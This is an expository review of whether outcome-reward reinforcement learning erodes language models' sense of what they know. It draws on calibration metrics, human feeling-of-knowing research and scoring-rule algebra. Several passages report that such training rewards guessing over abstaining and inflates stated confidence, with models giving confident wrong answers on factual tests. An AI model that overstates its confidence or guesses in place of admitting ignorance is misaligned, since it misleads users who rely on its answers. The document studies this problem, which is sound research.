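# Does outcome-based reinforcement learning erode a model's sense of what it knows?

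## What it means for a model to know what it knows, and what outcome reward trains

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers now train the strongest models heavily by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, in which an automatic checker scores only the final answer to a question, giving 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. This training has greatly improved results in mathematics and programming. Its effect on a model's ability to tell which questions it can answer is much less clear.

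The second ability matters because people mostly ask questions whose answers they cannot immediately check. If a model is right nine times in ten, its users still need some way to tell which answer is wrong. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of research on how models assess their own performance, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) write that a clinical system may need to answer "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts or key patient information is missing, so that the case goes to a clinician. They add that it remains unclear how later training stages affect such abilities.

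### From pretraining to outcome reward

Training starts with pretraining, which adjusts the model's parameters to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete training pipeline, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by 100 billion tokens of material chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. The version that reasons at length before answering then goes through three more stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and, last, training with outcome reward. SFT trains the model to imitate example responses, which turns a text predictor into an instruction-tuned assistant. DPO uses pairs of responses and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse.

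Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave that last stage its common name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The checker can be very simple. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, checked final answers to mathematics problems against known solutions and ran programs on test cases. They applied the method to a pretrained model without SFT first, and added only a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. The model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

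The algorithm in that experiment was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath (2024)* introduced. One step on one question runs as follows. The model samples a group of responses, 16 in the DeepSeek-R1 work, each with its own reasoning and its own final answer. The checker grades them; suppose that 4 are right and 12 are wrong. Each response then receives an advantage, which is its reward measured against the group:

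advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right responses and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. A clipping rule and a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model keep the update small. If all 16 responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) points out this limitation for questions that are too easy or too hard.

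This calculation does not include confidence, so any change in the model's self-assessment is a side effect. A lucky guess earns the same +1.73 as a sound derivation, and "I don't know" earns the same 0 as a wrong answer, so the reward favours guessing.

### Four places to look for self-assessment

A model's knowledge boundary is the line between what it knows and what it does not. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes more than one such boundary. The outward boundary includes what a model answers correctly under every phrasing the researchers tried. The parametric boundary is wider and includes whatever at least one phrasing can elicit. A fact can therefore be stored in the model's parameters and still be missing from its answer to a particular prompt.

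For a model that reasons before answering, the boundary also depends on whether one asks before or after the reasoning. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) distinguish the chance that the model will solve a problem, estimated from the question alone, from the chance that the answer it has just produced is right, estimated with the reasoning in view. The human counterpart of the first estimate is the feeling of knowing, a judgment, made before answering, that one can answer. If the model gets lucky and finds an easily checked solution to a difficult problem, the first estimate could properly be low and the second high.

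Researchers can look for a model's sense of what it knows in four places. The first is the answer distribution, meaning the probabilities of the tokens in an answer or the agreement among repeated samples. If 18 of 20 samples end in the same answer, the confidence is 0.9. The second is stated confidence, where the model writes "80%" or "fairly sure" in its response. The third is abstention, or declining to answer. Abstention depends on both monitoring, which is assessing how likely an answer is to be right, and a criterion, which is the confidence required before answering, so two models with identical monitoring can decline at very different rates. The fourth is the internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these activations whether the answer will be right. A successful probe shows that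 the information is present in the network, but not that the model uses it.

These signals overlap but are not the same. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured all of them in one study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options, recorded token probabilities and stated confidence, and then asked the same questions again with a fifth option to abstain. In all four models analysed, stated confidence helped predict abstention beyond what token probabilities could, even though it was worse at predicting which answers were right. Activations just before the answer held more information than either measure. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, pushing those activations towards high confidence made abstention rarer, and pushing them towards low confidence made it more common. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained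 on only 4% of questions, too few to analyse, so its abstentions alone would have been almost no guide to its other signals.

In a related two-phase design, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence is more closely related to whether it will later stand by its answer than to whether the answer is true. The gap between what a model's activations encode and what it outputs can be even wider. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six pretrained models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes of the activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked them the wrong way round. This task concerns a property of a text rather than the model's own knowledge, so it is only an analogy for self-knowledge.

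"Erosion" can mean four things. Repeated answers to the same question may come to agree whether or not they are right. The model's stated confidence may cluster near 100%. The model may begin to answer questions that it used to decline. Or its activations may lose the information that separated right answers from wrong ones. Only the fourth is a full loss, because in the other three cases the network may still contain the information, and a better way of reading it out could recover it.

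### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination make a confidence signal useful, and a signal can have one without the other. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence is overall.

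The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. A perfect ECE is 0. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It depends on both calibration and discrimination, and it is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score.

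Suppose a model is right half the time and gives 0.99 confidence to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1 because every right answer ranks above every wrong one. But the model is very poorly calibrated. With ten bins of equal width, all the answers fall into the top bin, where average confidence is 0.97 and accuracy is 0.5, so ECE is 0.47. (ECE depends somewhat on the binning; finer bins that separate the two values give 0.48.) Servajean and Servajean (2026) use a similar case in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, with 100% confidence for right answers and 99% for wrong ones.

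If the same model instead gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, its confidence equals its average accuracy, so ECE is 0. But AUROC is 0.5, because the signal doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates this with a classifier that labels ten pictures "cat" at 0.7 confidence when seven of them are cats. The constant signal also has the better Brier score, at 0.25 against 0.45. Yet the badly calibrated signal is more useful to anyone who knows how its scores relate to correctness. A user could keep only correct answers by discarding every answer below 0.97, and a developer could rescale the scores to get perfect confidence. Rescaling a constant signal can't separate correct answers from wrong ones. A study that reports only ECE may therefore show severe damage when a simple correction would fix it, or no damage when the model gives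 every answer the same confidence.

### What a fair before-and-after test needs

A test of erosion has to compare the same model before and after training, on the same questions. Even then the standard scores mislead, because outcome reward raises accuracy, and higher accuracy lowers ECE by itself. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show this with a model that gives the same confidence *q* to every answer. If its accuracy *a* is no higher than *q*, then

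ECE = *q* − *a*

If the model always states 0.95 confidence and training raises its accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7, ECE falls from 0.45 to 0.25 and the Brier score from 0.45 to 0.27, even though its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The effect is also large in real models. Across 40 comparisons, each between two models on one dataset, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between differences in accuracy and differences in ECE, and the model that looked better calibrated often no longer did once they controlled for accuracy.

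They offer two main corrections. The first keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, a median of 78% of the questions in their experiments. Its drawback, when comparing a model before and after training, is that it discards the questions on which training changed the result. The second keeps every question and reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches that of the less accurate model. In the example above, each right answer after training would count 0.71 and each wrong one 1.67. Weighted accuracy then returns to 0.5 and ECE to 0.45, which correctly removes the apparent improvement.

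Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also warn that ECE may fall trivially during reinforcement learning. They add a measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. A rise in this measure while accuracy is also rising is good evidence of growing overconfidence. A fall proves little, because the measure, like ECE, shrinks as accuracy rises even if confidence stays constant.

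AUROC does not depend on the proportion of right answers in this mechanical way, but a change in AUROC may still reflect a change in skill alone. Servajean and Servajean explain that skill at the task limits how much information is available for judging one's answers. Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, which expresses the quality of confidence ratings on the same scale as task performance. It was designed for tasks with two possible answers, which limits its use on open-ended questions.

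The method of measuring confidence must also stay the same. Outcome reward tends to lengthen responses, and a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so 1,000 tokens at 0.999 each give only 0.37. A model that has only been pretrained has had little practice following instructions, so asking it for a percentage may test its grasp of the format more than its self-assessment.

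Finally, a fair test has to separate outcome reward from other kinds of training, which studies often lump together. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then maximises the predicted score. DPO uses such comparisons without a reward model. Both can reward a confident tone if the people or models comparing the responses like it, whereas an outcome reward depends on the answer alone. SFT uses no reward, and a model may copy the level of certainty in its examples. The algorithm's name is not enough to identify the kind of training. For example, *DeepSeekMath* ran GRPO with a learned reward model.

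Many published models went through several of these training stages. DeepSeek-R1 had SFT and, late in training, rewards based on preferences, so comparing it with its pretrained base cannot isolate the effect of outcome reward. Guo and colleagues also released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no SFT and is much better suited to that comparison. The stage can matter a great deal. In the two models for which Laubrock had checkpoints (saved copies) from each stage, the change in the answers had already occurred during SFT.

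The Olmo 3 release allows cleaner comparisons because it includes checkpoints from every stage and a set of "RL-Zero" models trained by RLVR directly from the base model. However, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the base model's earlier training.

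## What drives people's confidence in their own memory

Comparing a model before and after training can show that its confidence changed, but predicting the change requires some idea of where confidence comes from. Psychologists have studied that question in people since the 1960s. Most now think that people judge whether they know an answer from cues, such as how familiar the question sounds and how easily an answer comes to mind, rather than by checking memory directly. These cues usually accompany correct answers, but researchers can construct cases where they don't.

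### Direct access or inference

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, ran the first experiments on the feeling of knowing. When people couldn't recall the answer to a question, they judged whether they would recognise it. They then took a multiple-choice test. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, the judgments predicted fairly well which answers people would recognise.

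Hart proposed that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an item is in memory, even when they can't retrieve it. Such a monitor would save them from searching for things they never learned. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares it to a computer's file directory, which lists the files on a disk without opening them. Koriat argues instead that people start searching and infer whether they know the item from whatever comes to mind, so their judgment goes wrong when the search does.

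Experiments can distinguish the two accounts. If a monitor detects the answer itself, the feeling of knowing should depend on whether the answer is in memory. If people instead infer from cues that they know the answer, an experimenter should be able to strengthen the feeling without adding the answer to memory, or improve memory for the answer without changing the feeling.

Koriat also found a flaw in the usual method of measuring the feeling of knowing. Suppose a researcher asks for the principality between France and Spain. A person who said "Andorra" would get the next question, while a person who said "Liechtenstein" would have to rate their feeling of knowing. This procedure assumes that people already know when they are right, which is what is being studied. The request for a rating also reveals to people that their answer was wrong.

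### Familiarity of the question

People often feel that they know an answer because they recognise the question. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, trained people on arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, repeating some of them many times. For each problem, people had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it, which was meant to be too short for them to retrieve the answer first. They then had 1.4 seconds to begin their answer if they chose retrieval, or 20 seconds if they chose calculation. Their choices were mostly accurate. But when the researchers changed the operator, so that a familiar pair of numbers now called for multiplication instead of addition, people chose retrieval just as often as for the original problem, even though they had never learned the new answer.

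One objection is that people had glimpsed the old answer, which was now wrong. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997) tested this with 25 people in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*. They showed some problems repeatedly but, five times out of seven, cleared the screen as soon as people chose between retrieving the answer and calculating it. People therefore saw these problems often but seldom worked out the answers. If a glimpse of some answer drove the choice, they should rarely have chosen retrieval for these problems. Instead, they chose retrieval more often the more familiar a problem was. The same happened in a second experiment, a day after people had become familiar with the problems.

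Word pairs give similar results. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, taught people cue-target word pairs. Generating the target instead of reading it improved recall but did not change the feeling of knowing. Rating the cue word for pleasantness beforehand strengthened the feeling of knowing but did not improve recall. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the feeling comes from detecting the target in memory. The separation was less clear in a further experiment with general knowledge questions, where earlier exposure to either the cue or the target strengthened the feeling.

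Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) had people learn two lists of cue-target pairs. When people could not recall a target from the second list, their feeling of knowing it was stronger if its cue had also appeared in the first list. Repeating the targets had no such effect. However, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) point out in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* that in one of these experiments the repeated cues also led people to produce more answers, both right and wrong. Familiar cues may therefore strengthen the feeling of knowing partly by bringing more to mind.

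### How much comes to mind

Koriat argues that the feeling of knowing depends on how much information a memory search brings up and how easily it comes, whether or not the information is correct. In Koriat's 1993 experiment, 30 students saw a string of four consonants for one second and then named the colours of printed words for 18 seconds. They then reported as many of the letters as they could, rated their chance of recognising the string on a scale from 0 to 100, and tried to pick it out from eight options.

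| Letters reported | Mean feeling of knowing | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

Ratings rose with the number of letters people gave, and recognition generally did too. Koriat then counted right and wrong letters separately. Among strings with the same number of right letters, more wrong letters went with a higher rating in 19 of 20 comparisons, but with worse recognition in 15 of 19. People were treating wrong letters as a sign that they knew the string.

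The students' ratings were still accurate overall because 89% of the letters they reported were right. The number of right letters also varied more from string to string than the number of wrong ones (a variance of 1.08 against 0.33), so the total number of letters reported mostly reflected the right ones. Koriat and Levy-Sadot report that the ratings predicted recognition with an average rank correlation of 0.55, on a scale from −1 to 1, while a plain count of the letters reached 0.58, so the ratings were no better a guide than the count. Koriat concludes that the accuracy of such judgments reflects the quality of people's memory more than their insight into it.

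If that is right, people's confidence should be misplaced when most of what comes to mind is wrong. In a sample of Israeli participants, 42% gave a wrong answer when asked which US state Yale University is in, and none gave the right one. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right one at 45% on average, but only 8% did. Another group was asked which state the College of William and Mary is in. No one offered an answer, and people rightly felt that they did not know. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, found more generally that questions that prompted answers more often, right or wrong, produced a stronger feeling of knowing, regardless of whether people could later recognise the right answer.

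Koriat and Levy-Sadot separately varied how familiar a question's subject was and how much it brought to mind. They wrote 18 sets of four questions. One set asked who composed and who choreographed *Swan Lake* and a little-known ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. People can think of many composers but few choreographers. Forty students tried to answer and then rated, from 25% to 100%, their chance of picking the right answer from four. The average rating was 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones. It was 45% when the category had many members and 38% when it had few, and nearly all of this difference came from the familiar subjects. Logically, having more candidates should make people less sure of finding the right one. The comparison is imperfect because the questions about large categories were also somewhat easier.

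### Ease and repetition

Ease of retrieval can mislead people about what they will remember later, even when the answer is right. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998), in *The Mismeasure of Memory*, asked 80 students 20 general knowledge questions. The students pressed a key as soon as they had an answer, typed it in, and predicted their chance of writing the same answer on a blank sheet 20 minutes later. The researchers sorted each student's answers into four groups by speed, with average times ranging from 2.8 seconds in the fastest group to 10 seconds in the slowest. Students expected to remember the fastest answers best and the slowest worst, but the opposite happened. The researchers attribute this to a long search being more memorable than a quick one. The students had judged how well they would remember answering a question by how easily they found the answer.

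The design does not fully isolate the effect of ease of recall, since people recall facts they know well quickly and may give them higher predictions for other reasons. Benjamin and colleagues reply that deeper knowledge should have improved later recall too. They do not regard ease as a bad cue in general, because facts that are easy to recall now are usually easy to recall later.

Kelley and Lindsay (1993) had people read a list of words before a general knowledge test. Some of the words were correct answers to the questions and others were plausible wrong ones. Reading a wrong answer beforehand made people give it more often, more quickly and with more confidence.

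Repeating whole statements has a similar effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) found that people judged plausible statements more likely to be true when they had encountered them in earlier sessions, whether or not the statements were true. Hertwig, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1997) called this rise in confidence the reiteration effect and used it to help explain hindsight bias. Repetition from the same source adds no evidence, but it makes a statement easier to process. Bernstein (2005) lists judgments of truth, liking and duration among the many that this ease affects.

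### Agreement among one's own considerations

Koriat later proposed the self-consistency model of confidence, published in 2012, which resembles a common way of measuring confidence in language models. In Koriat's model, a person facing two possible answers brings to mind a small sample of considerations, each supporting one answer. The person chooses the answer that most of the considerations support, and confidence depends on how consistently they support it.

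Suppose that people each draw seven considerations, and that each consideration has a 70% chance of favouring answer A. Then 87% of people will choose A, with 74% of their considerations supporting it on average. The other 13% will choose B, with average support of only 61%. People who give the popular answer are therefore more confident, whether or not that answer is true. This means that higher confidence accompanies the right answer only when the popular answer is right, and otherwise accompanies the wrong one.

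Koriat had seen this reversal long before proposing the model. In a 1976 study, people matched pairs of opposites in their own language with pairs in an unrelated one. Higher confidence ratings went with the answer most people chose, even when that answer was wrong. In the 2012 paper, Koriat found the same pattern in other tasks, including general knowledge. A test made up mostly of questions that people get right would not reveal the problem.

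### What payoffs change

The experiments so far concern how people judge what they know, which is separate from whether they go on to answer. Nelson and Narens (1990), as summarised by Oh and Gobet (2025) in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, divided thinking about memory into two levels. A person searches memory at the object level and supervises the search at the meta level. Monitoring passes information to the meta level, such as how close the answer seems, and control passes decisions back, such as whether to continue or give up. The criterion for answering is part of control.

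Researchers separate the two by comparing forced report, where people must answer every question, with free report, where they may skip some. Payoffs matter a lot in free report. In the letter experiment, Koriat gave one point for each correct letter, but no points if any letter was wrong. In trial runs without this rule, students had tended to report either all four letters or none.

The arithmetic experiment had an even stronger incentive. A correct answer earned 50 points from memory but only 5 by calculation, so someone sure of calculating correctly would gain on average by choosing retrieval whenever its chance of success was above 10%. With equal payoffs, the same person would choose retrieval only when certain it would succeed. Schunn and colleagues used the large bonus because they expected that people would otherwise play safe and calculate every time. The bonus could change how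 often people chose retrieval without changing how familiar any problem felt.

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) tested the distinction directly. People first had to answer every question in a general knowledge test and rate their confidence in each answer. They then went through the questions again, this time free to withhold answers, with a reward for right answers and a penalty for wrong ones. People gave the answers in which they had been confident and withheld the rest. A heavier penalty raised their criterion for answering, so a larger share of what they reported was right, but they reported fewer right answers in total. With deceptive questions, monitoring was poor, in that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, and the freedom to withhold helped much less despite the payoffs.

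Hampton (2001) gave a similar choice to two rhesus monkeys, which can't report confidence in words. The monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, could either take a memory test for a chance at a favourite food or decline it and get a less preferred food for certain. On some trials they had to take the test. Both monkeys did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, so their decisions carried information about their memory.

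Monitoring and the criterion can also be told apart in language models. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. From the replies they computed a measure of discrimination:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model says "yes" about questions it answers correctly, and the false alarm rate is how often it says "yes" about questions it gets wrong. The function z converts each rate to a position on the standard normal curve, so that a general readiness to say "yes" largely cancels out. GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95, but GPT 5.2 claimed to know 93% of the answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 82%. The published figures imply that GPT 5.2 said "yes" to about 77% of the questions it got wrong, against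 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models differ mainly in their criterion, so comparing false alarms alone would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 seem to have much better self-knowledge.

### Two predictions for outcome reward

If a model's confidence also depends on cues such as ease and agreement, then training that makes its answers more fluent and consistent, without making them equally more accurate, should inflate its confidence. The self-consistency calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the popular answer is right on 60% of questions and each consideration has a 70% chance of favouring it. Average agreement is then 73% and accuracy is 57%. If training raises the 70% to 90% without changing which answers are popular, agreement rises to 90% but accuracy rises only to 60%. The gap between confidence and accuracy doubles, from about 15 percentage points to 30.

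Outcome reward need not have this effect. It raises the probability of answers that pass the checker, so on many questions agreement among samples and accuracy should rise together, and the extra confidence would be justified. The prediction concerns questions where the model's answers become more consistent but not much more accurate, perhaps because the questions are unlike those in training. The clearest evidence against it would be a model whose answers to such questions become more uniform while its stated confidence stays the same. Later sections report how much agreement has risen in practice.

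The payoff experiments, by contrast, suggest that if rewards act on the criterion, outcome reward can change how often a model abstains while leaving its monitoring intact. A model that used to decline difficult questions might start guessing at them, yet its confidence might still rank right answers above wrong ones as reliably as before. A suitable change in the instructions or the payoff should then restore selective answering without the model relearning what it knows. If monitoring had deteriorated, a stricter criterion would make the model decline more questions but would not help it choose which ones.

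Both effects could occur in the same model. Its answers might become more uniform, which would inflate its confidence, while the reward also lowered the confidence threshold for answering. Either effect could reduce abstention, so a fall in abstention alone would not show which had occurred.

### Where the analogy is weak

When Koriat and Goldsmith told people about a penalty, people changed what they reported, but their knowledge of the questions stayed much the same during the session. Outcome-based reinforcement learning differs mainly in that the payoff changes the model's parameters repeatedly, over millions of graded answers. Those same parameters produce the model's answers, stated confidence and internal activations. The human results therefore show that a payoff given as an instruction can leave monitoring unchanged, but they can't show that monitoring survives when the payoff is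 the training signal.

The cues also differ. People can judge how easily an answer came by how long it took, but a language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, whether the question is easy or hard. The closest equivalent to response time is the probability the model assigns to the tokens in its answer. Agreement among sampled answers is a closer match to Koriat's model, but researchers usually collect the samples in separate runs, so the language model does not have access to them when it states its confidence.

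The gap between storing a fact and recalling it is a better parallel. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could reproduce it when given the passage that originally preceded it, and as recalled if the model could answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly available. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. A feeling of knowing would be useful to such a model because it could indicate when further reasoning was worthwhile.

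The human results also do not rule out something like Hart's monitor in a language model. The information about correctness that Kumaran and colleagues found in activations could come from such a monitor, or from cues such as the familiarity of the question. Park and colleagues tried to limit the influence of familiarity by teaching models invented facts. They found that models trained to judge their knowledge of ordinary trivia also became better at judging what they knew of the invented facts.

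## What a reward for correct answers does to confidence in theory

Outcome reward is an incentive scheme, like those in the human experiments, and simple algebra shows which behaviour it rewards most. The algebra supports the prediction that a model will start guessing where it used to decline to answer. It also supports the prediction that its answers will agree with one another more than their accuracy warrants, but only on certain kinds of question.

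### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a chance *p* of being right. Under outcome reward,

expected reward for answering = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

expected reward for abstaining = 0

Answering is never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever *p* is above zero. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance, beats "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this holds whatever a model believes about the right answer, since at least one answer must have a chance of earning the point that abstaining never earns.

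GRPO converts this incentive into updates to the model. Suppose that 8 of 16 responses to a question are "I don't know" and 8 are guesses, one of them right. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the right guess gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other 15 responses get −0.26 each. The guesses average +0.26 and the abstentions −0.26, so the update makes guessing more common even though seven of the eight guesses were wrong.

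Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with evaluation, where the same payoff affects which models developers prefer, while outcome reward applies it at every training step. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

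An obvious remedy is to charge for errors. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and abstaining still earns 0, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is positive only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering pay only above a confidence of *t*, one therefore sets

*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a confidence threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. With a penalty of 3 points, an answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average, and one with an 80% chance gains 0.2.

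Chow worked out the equivalent rule for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes Chow's model, which penalizes both errors and abstentions. In this model, the best system abstains when its expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *d* for an abstention, the system should abstain when 1 − *p* is greater than *d*, so *d* corresponds to 1 − *t*. Outcome reward penalizes an abstention as much as an error, which sets *d* to 1. The chance of error can't exceed 1, so the system should never abstain.

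A developer can also score errors 0 and abstentions *t*. Kalai and colleagues show that this is the same scoring rule on a different scale. GRPO would give both versions identical advantages, since it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation.

This algebra does not depend on how well the model can estimate *p*. Under outcome reward, a model that knew every *p* exactly would guess as freely as one that knew none of them. The incentive lowers the criterion for answering to zero and does not act on monitoring. An error penalty makes monitoring valuable because the model has to judge whether *p* is above the threshold for answering. Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how their SimpleQA answers would be scored. The models abstained more when the penalty for errors was higher, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below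 zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. These models have been through many kinds of training, so the result cannot be attributed to outcome reward.

### No direct pressure on stated confidence

Outcome reward does not depend on any confidence the model reports with its answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe a reward by two functions of the stated confidence *c*, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. For outcome reward these functions are the constants 1 and 0, so the expected reward is *p*, the probability that the answer is right, whether the model states 5% or 95% confidence.

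The effect also depends on where the model states its confidence. When the confidence comes after the answer, the answer has already fixed the grade, so every number the model might write would receive the same advantage. Averaged over those numbers, the direct update to the confidence tokens is zero. Any systematic change in them must come indirectly, through parameters that training adjusts for other reasons. A remark such as "I'm sure of this" in the middle of the reasoning can affect the answer. If such remarks stop the model from abandoning correct solutions, outcome reward will make them more common.

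Tan and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, was more overconfident after training with outcome reward than after training with rewards that also scored its confidence. This is consistent with the algebra, since outcome reward does not push a model that starts out overconfident to lower its stated confidence.

### Two objectives, two best distributions

Outcome reward does, however, act directly on the answer distribution. Suppose a model can't tell apart a set of questions, each with two possible answers, A and B, and A is right for 60% of them. Each question has a fixed correct answer, so the uncertainty comes from the model's inability to tell the questions apart. Let *q* be the probability that the model answers A.

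Pretraining minimises log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the text actually said. If the text agrees with the truth, the average loss is

−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)

This is lowest at *q* = 0.6, where it is 0.673. At *q* = 0.99 it is 1.848, and it grows without limit as *q* approaches 1, because the model gives almost no probability to an answer that turns out to be right 40% of the time. Outcome reward maximises expected correctness instead:

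0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

The expected reward is 0.52 at *q* = 0.6 and rises to 0.6 at *q* = 1, so the best policy is always to give A. The formula has no bonus for setting *q* to 0.6 and no penalty for certainty.

Kalai and colleagues give a more general reason why log loss encourages calibration. They pick a probability threshold, multiply the model's probability for every text above it by a common factor, and renormalise. As the factor moves away from 1, the loss initially changes at a rate equal to the gap between the total probability the model gives these texts and how often they occur. If there is a gap, some rescaling would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make such adjustments should end up with little or no gap. A small gap at a given threshold is a weaker requirement than a low ECE. The argument also concerns agreement with the training text, so a common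 misconception could get a high probability.

Losing this kind of calibration isn't always harmful. A pretrained model that has never seen a person's birthday should spread its probability over all 365 dates, so most of the dates it generates will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a calibrated pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always abstained on unknown birthdays would be less faithful to the text but more useful. Outcome reward also moves the model away from the pretrained distribution, but towards guessing instead of abstaining. If one date seems even slightly more likely than the others, the best policy is to give that date every time. Twenty samples would then all give the same date, with roughly a 0.3% chance of being right, whereas the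 pretrained model's varied dates at least indicated that it didn't know.

A penalty for moving away from the reference copy of the model can stop this process early. If the reference model gives A with probability 0.6 and the penalty has weight β, the best policy multiplies the odds of A by *e* to the power 0.2/β. A weight of 0.1 stops *q* at 0.92, while a weight of 0.01 lets it rise almost to 1. Ma and colleagues set the weight to zero in training.

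### What partial sharpening preserves

Training rarely reaches the optimum, so what happens on the way there matters more. A simple way to imitate the process is to raise each answer's probability to the fourth power and renormalise. With two answers,

new *q* = *q*⁴ / (*q*⁴ + (1 − *q*)⁴)

Suppose a model was perfectly calibrated beforehand, with equal numbers of questions on which its favoured answer had a probability of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The formula turns these into 0.835, 0.967, 0.996 and 0.9998. If the model always gives its favoured answer, accuracy stays at 75% while average confidence rises from 75% to 95%, so ECE goes from 0 to 0.20. AUROC stays at 0.67 because the questions are still ranked in the same order by confidence. Anyone who knew the formula could reverse it and restore perfect calibration.

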